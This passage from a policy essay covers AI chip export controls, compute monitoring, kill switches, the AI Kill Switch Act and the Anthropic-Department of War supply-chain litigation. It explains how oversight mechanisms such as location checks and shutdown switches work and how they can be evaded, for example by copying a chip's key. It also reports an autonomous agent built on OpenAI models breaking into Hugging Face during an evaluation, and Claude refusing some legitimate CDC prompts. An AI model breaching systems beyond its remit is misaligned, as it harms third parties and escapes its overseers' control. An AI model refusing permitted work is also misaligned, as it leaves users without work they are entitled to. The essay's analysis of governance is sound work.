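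Congress is now considering several bills to tighten the controls, including the Chip Security Act. Another, H.R. 6875, would generally bar BIS from licensing certain chips for China unless Congress approved the licence by joint resolution, which needs both houses and normally the president's signature. As with exceptions under CoCom, a single refusal would usually be enough to block a sale. An administration that wanted to sell chips for revenue or as part of a trade deal would have to persuade Congress first, but it could still refuse a sale alone.

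## Compute monitoring

Compute monitoring is a way to find out where AI chips went and what they are being used for, whereas an export licence records where they are supposed to go. The least intrusive method is a register of sales, backed by inspections. Checks on cloud customers, location checks and meters inside the chip each reveal more.

### Registers, inspections and customer checks

A sales register lists who bought each chip and where the seller shipped it. It shows how many chips a company should have, but not whether the company still has them. Inspectors can check by visiting the data centre and matching serial numbers against the list, though they learn only what was there that day. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips, requires only "periodic" visits. A company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors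 arrive, so Rehman would add random visits, as in nuclear inspections.

The buyer of a chip is often a cloud provider that rents it out, and then only the provider knows who is using it. Ansari describes proposed rules under which providers would verify each large customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. A provider could also add up the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code. But it would not see the customer's use of other providers, so a developer who split a training run equally among four providers would show each one only a quarter of the total.

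Providers can also guess what kind of work a customer is doing from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. If large training runs are rare, most alarms could still be false. For example, if 20 of 1,000 clusters are training large models and the classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of each group, it would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980. The 95 per cent figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

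### Timing a chip's reply

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The looser limit of 1,500 km given earlier assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which a radio link can approach.

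The table below gives approximate figures for a server in Singapore.

| Chip's location | Distance | Fastest reply through fibre | Fastest reply at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 320 km | 3.2 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms | 6 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |

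A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen at either speed. It doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but a second server can narrow that down. If the chip also answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond through fibre, it must be within 100 km of that city.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one. Cables bend and networks get busy, so a chip that is legitimately in Jakarta might take 15 milliseconds and fail the test. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal. It would work better to copy the secret key, leave the copy on a computer in Singapore and ship the chip to Shenzhen. The method therefore depends on how hard it is to extract the key from the chip.

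The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the location check's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to identify a building, or even to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru across the border. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in Shenzhen could rent a chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the chip would pass every test.

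Location verification is neutral in operation because it measures a chip's location the same way for any principal, but its effect depends on who writes the list of permitted places. A reply that places a chip near Kuala Lumpur clears the chip's owner if Malaysia is on the list, but the same reply becomes evidence against the owner if a new principal removes Malaysia.

### Metering what a chip computes

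A meter would count the operations a chip performs. The licence-checking blocks that Ansari describes could do this, since each has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add about half a per cent to the 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100. A cheaper design would reuse the counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this the option most vulnerable to cheating, because engineers built those counters for debugging and made them accessible through the chip's firmware.

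A chip's meter records only the total number of operations performed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If 10,000 H100s each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁶ in about 290 days, and each chip's meter would read 10²². A chip that ran thousands of small, unrelated jobs over the same period could show the same reading.

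To find the large run, an inspector would also need to know which chips had worked together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that encrypted links between chips could help verify this. The inspector would then know roughly how large a developer's biggest training run was, and a competitor would pay for that information. But the inspector could not tell from the run's size whether the model was for designing medicines or weapons.

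Regulators currently have to rely on developers' own reports of how much computing they used. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had not set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

### A chip maker watching its customers

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first, and customers used it to look after their own chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia would now use the service to check on customers, with the aim of combating "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service covers more than 100,000 chips and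 uses data from the servers and the timing of their replies to infer whether the chips are where they should be.

Nvidia gave no start date. It seems to enforce the rule mainly through commercial pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A provider that depends on Nvidia's chips would find it hard to refuse. The rule also discriminates by nationality, because it doesn't apply to neoclouds based in the United States.

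A company can have its own reasons for wanting this information. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and linked them to train AI, against the terms of service. Monitoring could help Nvidia stop them and keep charging more for its data-centre chips, but this would do little for anyone's security. By contrast, Alphabet reportedly tracks the AI chips in its own data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet does not sell those chips, so tracking them gives it little power over anyone except thieves and its own staff.

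Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief, who will report to Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Huang and the board both have an interest in selling more chips, but the US government may see the results too. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for government audits. Nvidia would then operate the system partly on the government's behalf, even before any law required it to.

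### A state enforcing export rules

The Chip Security Act would extend monitoring to advanced data-centre chips that any company exports from the United States. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of it for the annual defence bill in June. It lists four kinds of mechanism that the Commerce Department could require:

- inspectors audit or count the chips at the approved site from time to time;
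- a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, periodically certifies that all the chips are accounted for;
- a trusted server times the chips' replies;
- the company uses some other method that the department finds convincing.

Certification would favour American companies. A US cloud company in Malaysia could vouch for the chips it controls there, but a Malaysian one would first have to persuade the department that it was reliable. The department could also require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties, taking foreign policy into account.

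| Step | Deadline | If the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Department proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, and exported chips need a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Department may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the review | December 2030 |

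The department could move faster than these limits require. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, and Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadline. The duties also became looser. The committee's March 2026 text required the final rule to make companies report any failure to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, but Huizenga's text says only that the rule "may" include this.

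The Commerce Secretary would have much more freedom over the list of forbidden destinations. The list starts with countries under a US arms embargo, and the Secretary could add "any other country" without meeting a stated test. Waiving the bill's requirements would be harder, since the Secretary would have to consult three other departments, make specific findings and send Congress a detailed analysis 30 days in advance. A Secretary could therefore tighten the controls to pressure a country more easily than a successor could waive them.

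The Secretary could also keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could help verify a future treaty. That might be a good use of them, but the companies would be handing over the information for a different purpose.

Supporters often call the bill narrow. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an early draft as prohibiting any feature that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's wording seems weaker. It doesn't plainly forbid a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip working outside a set area, though it doesn't direct the department to require them either. The reviews of stronger mechanisms would have to examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use". A court might still decide that the department could not require a kill switch.

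Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, wants to go further. Reuters reported that his original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from booting up. He intends to introduce a separate bill next year that would require a licence before an advanced chip could connect.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, asked it to confirm his account.

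Foster is hardly neutral, but other evidence supports his basic point. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites Nvidia's own statement that location-checking software is "technically feasible to develop", and says prototypes already run on H100s. Eighteen days after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Rough tracking of cooperative customers is clearly feasible, but it is less certain that the method would work against a smuggler with time, money and physical possession of the chip.

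The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. A House committee had approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other measures on chip exports to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and reports that the text could appear within days.

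### How Beijing saw the same feature

A location check that reassures the government running it can alarm the government whose companies use the chips. In late July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said the US government would let it resume H20 chip sales to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control.

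Foster had told reporters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology for tracking, and independent experts had agreed. The bill's supporters took this to show that tracking would be cheap and quick to introduce, while the Chinese regulator treated similar claims as a reason to suspect the chips.

Timing a reply doesn't let anyone read a chip's data or shut it down, so the regulator was alleging far more than a location check. But a Chinese buyer couldn't easily confirm that a foreign chip's firmware did nothing else. Both sides also had commercial motives. Suspicion of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers, while Nvidia had just regained access to a very large market and could lose it again. Nvidia's later actions don't contradict its denial, since a program that customers knowingly install is not a backdoor. Even so, Fleet Intelligence lets an American company know roughly where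 a foreign company keeps its chips, which is part of what Beijing feared.

China's objections have since moved beyond a single chip. After Congress took up the three chip measures for the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Verifying a treaty

O'Gara and colleagues argue that if two states agreed to limit AI training but couldn't verify compliance, each might race ahead for fear that the other was cheating. Monitoring under a treaty would also be mutual, whereas Malaysia has no way of tracking chips in the United States. Mutual monitoring would be closer to neutral, at least between states that both had many chips. A state with few chips would reveal little and might learn a great deal, unless the treaty limited who could see the readings.

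Treaty inspectors face a harder opponent than Nvidia does. A neocloud wants to keep buying chips, so it has a reason to leave the software running. A cheating government controls the building and the guards, and can take a chip apart in its own laboratory. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to withstand every attack, as long as it shows signs of tampering afterwards. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals on nuclear material so they can tell if someone has tampered with it.

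Some methods don't involve touching the chips. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, and its power consumption gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. But a climate simulation also uses a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to suspect an innocent site.

In a taxonomy published in April 2026, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative, and considers which would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many, and self-regulation by industry. Cloud billing records can be used now, and customer identity checks need some engineering but no basic research. For domestic rules, where providers are likely to cooperate, Ansari thinks the counters already on chips could be used in the near term. But the mechanisms that treaties most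 need are the least mature, including tamper-resistant meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware.

Meters would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work had started when the taxonomy appeared, they would be in general use between late 2031 and early 2034. A treaty could use meters to cover new chips only if chipmakers agreed to include them, and that agreement is easiest to get while a few companies in allied countries dominate the industry. Ansari warns that their dominance may end before the technology is ready.

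Until then, the available methods are mostly useful to whoever already has power over the chip's owner. Nvidia can threaten to stop supplying a customer, and the Commerce Department can threaten to refuse a licence. A treaty body could make neither threat unless its members acted on its behalf.

### Would monitoring replace anything worse?

Some advocates of compute monitoring also warn of its risks. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues warn that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties and entrench those who already hold power. They recommend excluding small-scale computing, using methods that protect privacy, and regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms could expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

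Yet O'Gara and colleagues see the options these mechanisms would give governments as an advantage. They argue that researchers can't predict which policies will seem desirable, so researchers should build tools that governments can choose whether to use. If the risks from AI grow quickly, having a tested meter ready could save years. But every later government would have the same options, including one that wanted to know which universities or opposition groups were training models.

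The policy researcher Dean Ball sees shortcomings in compute governance as a framework for the transition to advanced AI, though he does not dismiss it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government instead authorise several competing private bodies. A developer that chose to meet one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what its users did with its models. Ball also thinks regulators should focus on companies rather than individual models, partly because many compute thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Metering compute would not fix a badly chosen threshold. But Ball's private bodies would still have to check what developers told them, and an opt-in scheme could not locate a smuggled chip.

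Supporters of narrow mechanisms reply that monitoring reveals less than the alternatives. A timed reply reveals a rough distance, while an inspector inside a data centre may see the customers' names on the racks. Without any way to check, a government worried about smuggling through Malaysia might stop all sales there. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could make such a ban unnecessary. Huizenga's text similarly asks the department to consider looser export rules for countries whose chips have the mechanisms.

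This argument depends on whether governments and companies give up the more intrusive methods. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to want several layers of defence, and Nvidia's announcement includes more than one. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company will require the software and also send inspectors to check sites in person. Foreign neoclouds will therefore face two kinds of monitoring, and many will still need a US licence to buy the chips.

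## Kill switches

Timing a chip's response may show that the chip is in the wrong country, but stopping it requires a kill switch. People use the term "kill switch" for at least four different things.

### Four ways to stop an AI system

The simplest kill switch halts a running system. Whoever operates the computers ends the program or cuts the power, and the model stops within seconds. The operator can restart it later, but the shutdown may lose unsaved work or leave a task half done, such as a transfer of patients' records between two hospitals. The operator can stop only the copies on its own computers, so a copy on a customer's or a thief's server keeps running.

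A provider can also withdraw a service by closing accounts or refusing requests, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 export order. The model itself may keep running for other people, so the provider can cut off one customer and go on serving that customer's rivals.

A remote kill switch disables a chip, whatever model it is running. The keyholder sends a signed command, and the chip checks the signature and shuts down. An owner who expects the command can block it by unplugging the network cable. If the command locks the chip in software, a second command could unlock it, but burning out a circuit would disable the chip permanently.

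A chip with a lapsing licence runs only while it has a current permission. The issuer stops it by not granting the next one, rather than by sending a command to stop.

| Kill switch | Who can use it | What stops | How fast | Reversible? | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a running system | Operator of the computers | The copies on those computers | Seconds | Usually, with some lost work | It runs |
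| Withdrawing a service | Model provider | Access for chosen customers, or all | Minutes | Yes | It runs |
| Disabling chips remotely | Holder of the command key | Chosen chips, if the command reaches them | Minutes | Depends on the design | It runs |
| Letting a chip licence lapse | Licence issuer | Chips with no allowance left | Days to months | Yes, with a new licence | It stops |

The first two are in everyday use, but the two that act on chips still need research and development.

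### When silence means "stop"

Trains have both kinds of default. An emergency cord stops the train only if somebody pulls it. A dead man's handle stops it if the driver lets go, for example by fainting. Most AI kill switches work like the cord, while a licence that lapses unless renewed works like the handle.

A licence can work even on a chip with no internet connection. The maker stores the issuer's public key in the chip, which lets the chip check the issuer's signature but not forge it. When the owner asks for a licence, the issuer may demand an inspection before granting it. The licence is a small signed file that names the chip, sets an allowance of computation and carries a serial number, so that nobody can use it twice or on another chip. The owner takes the file to the data centre, on a memory stick if necessary. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it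 works. Counting operations is safer than setting an expiry date, because the owner could give an offline chip a false date. An Nvidia H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need an allowance of about 10²¹ operations for 30 days of constant work, or for 60 days if it worked half the time.

Suppose one country has exported 9,000 chips to another, and the two governments fall out over fishing rights. If the exporter has a remote off-switch, it must send a command to use it, which is an openly hostile act. The buyer can respond by disconnecting its data centres, so the chips keep running while the two sides argue. If the chips instead need a new licence every 90 days, the exporter can stop them by not renewing the licences, and its officials can blame a backlog. With renewal dates spread evenly, 100 chips stop each day, and half have stopped by day 45. Disconnecting doesn't help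 the buyer here, because the chips stop unless they receive a new licence. The buyer has to give way or find other chips within three months.

Chip owners would probably also find it harder to get a court to order a new licence when one lapses than to block a shutdown command, because American courts are generally more willing to forbid an act than to compel one.

The default also affects how much power a new principal gains on its first day. If a new government inherits a remote off-switch, the chips keep running until it uses the switch. If it inherits a licensing office, every chip owner soon needs a renewal, and the government can attach new conditions to it.

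The consequences of a stolen key also depend on the type of switch. A thief with the key to a remote off-switch can stop other people's chips. A thief with a licensing key can keep smuggled chips running, but would have to block the issuer's renewals to stop anyone else's.

Neither default is always safer. If chips run until they receive a stop command, a broken connection can leave a dangerous system working. If they stop unless their licences are renewed, a fire at the licensing office could eventually halt the chips in every hospital that uses them. Longer licences reduce that risk but make a real shutdown slower, because a chip renewed yesterday for 90 days could train a forbidden model for another 89. Expiring licences are therefore better for enforcing a lasting rule, such as a worldwide pause in AI training, than for responding to an emergency. The issuer could also promise to renew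 unless a court found a breach, which would put the owner in a much stronger position.

### A state that orders a company to stop

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would make AI companies keep the ability to stop their systems. It would apply only to developers of the most powerful systems, according to Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026.

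Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two tests for whether the bill covers a system. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would pay for 10,000 chips for about seven months. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little less than the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order.

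The revenue test could at first exempt the newest and most capable models, because a model released last month earned nothing last year, unless the rules treated successive versions as one system. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would define which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law.

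A company would have to report a covered incident to Homeland Security within 15 days. The Secretary could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. One ground for an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Whether an incident qualified would depend largely on which actions officials counted as risky. An AI agent can do a great deal of damage in 15 days, so in the first hours the company's own decision to stop it would matter more than the Secretary's.

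A company could face fines of $2 million a day for failing to maintain a switch and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If it earned $500 million a year from the system, 25 days of defiance would use up a year of that revenue. But if it earned more than $7.3 billion a year, it would take in over $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it comply.

The bill's appeal procedure also defaults to shutdown. If the company appealed, the shutdown would stay in force until the Secretary answered.

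#### The breach that prompted the bill

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu called the bill a response to a model that had "gone rogue", but it would probably not have covered the breach. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that the company offers to third parties. OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

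A government lawyer could reply that the harm happened at Hugging Face, well outside the test, and that the agent also used a version of GPT. That argument might persuade a court, but it would be a weak basis for an emergency order. The testing exemption makes sense because companies have to provoke dangerous behaviour to learn how to prevent it. Congress could keep the exemption for tests that stay inside the company's own systems and remove it once an agent gets out.

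#### For and against the power to order a shutdown

Supporters say the bill fills a gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the power to a foot on the brake. Supporters can also argue that an order would help a company that wanted to stop but feared losing customers to a rival that kept going.

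NVIDIA's objection to single points of failure also applies to kill switches, since an intruder who took over a company's shutdown system could cut off all of its customers at once. The worry that officials will abuse centralised control applies too. A company might give way to a Secretary on another matter just because the Secretary could order a shutdown.

The two sets of arguments mostly concern different parts of the bill. The duty to maintain a switch has value under any Secretary, because a company that loses control of its model will usually want to stop it. The power to order a shutdown changes the outcome only when the company would rather continue. Its effect then depends on whether the Secretary is right about the danger and whether the danger is the real reason for the order. Congress could adopt the duty without the power, or let an order expire after a few days unless a judge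 renewed it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If it fails, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will control the House in the new Congress.

### A state that fears its supplier

Lieu and Moran want AI companies to keep the power to stop their models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain partly because it feared the company had that power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the conflict in detail, and most of its facts are undisputed.

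US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

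That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

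On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

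The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made the formal designation. The following day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

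The department allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but some civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Anthropic never switched off the department's models during the dispute.

#### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it could not enter the system, alter the model, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. Nor could it read the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded. The two limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Michael's four-page memo of 2 March, which set out the department's case, had nevertheless warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

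Anthropic had slower ways to affect what the department could do. It trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and that training remains in the model after delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The company could also train the next version differently, or decline to supply one. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, so they might catch a change, although tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

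The department's fears also rested on two conversations. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

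Having to make a phone call during a battle would be a serious burden. But an officer who skipped the call would be breaking a contract, and Claude would keep working unless its training led it to refuse.

### Two rulings under different laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government no longer relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had a back door, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had broken the procurement statute. She accepted that the department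 was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law that only that court may apply in such cases. Both laws define a supply chain risk, but the newer definition is broader.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
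|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" its function | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" its function |
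| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". An army that could never update its model would fall behind, even if the old one kept working.

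The different definitions explain how the two courts could disagree about the designations. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the definitions don't explain why they disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection. The majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it contracts, and that the department acted only after Anthropic refused the new term.

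The timing is good evidence that the refusal set off the designation. It is weaker evidence that speech played no part, because Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had added to the risk.

#### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). In her dissent, she read "manipulate" alongside the verbs before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and argued that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states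 that Henderson thought Anthropic met the definition. This appears to be a mistake, since she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own discussion of the law suggests a different purpose. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for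 a prediction. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the designation remained in force.

### Ability and motive

The majority treated the ability to stop a product from working as a risk, whatever the motive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. It argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

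A good argument for this view resembles the argument that a kill switch is not neutral between parties, however well its holder behaves. Motives can also change. A new owner or chief executive could take over Anthropic after the military had come to depend on Claude, and Amodei's good intentions would then be no protection.

But the ability the majority identified is very common. Any supplier can decline the next order, and every AI company shapes its models through training. If that ability is enough to create a supply chain risk, the Secretary can choose which of many companies to exclude, and the choice depends largely on the Secretary's motive and no longer on the supplier's. CCIA, a technology trade group, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

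Henderson's distinction between open limits and sabotage also matters in practice, because a buyer can plan around a limit it knows about. The department knew of both limits, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If another company's model would have done nearly as well, the main burden of Anthropic's limits was having to switch suppliers. A hidden off-switch could do far more harm, because the department might discover it during an operation with no replacement ready.

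Openness about a model's limits is less reassuring when the buyer has no alternative. If only one company's model could do an essential job, even a well-publicised limit would give that company real power over military decisions. That would justify paying to keep a second supplier ready, or refusing to depend on the model at all, but it would not show that the company was a saboteur.

The majority's reasoning also creates a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act. To comply with the bill, a company would have to keep the ability to shut down a system that other people relied on. If the rules covered models running on military networks, the company would need the remote access that Anthropic did not have, and the Department of War could treat that access as a supply chain risk. The company could then lose military contracts. If it gave up the access to keep them, it could have to pay $2 million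 a day under the bill.

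## Model access controls

In June 2026 the US government took over part of Anthropic's decision about who can open an account. This takeover is the closest thing so far to a real case of a new party directing an AI control mechanism.

### How companies sort their users

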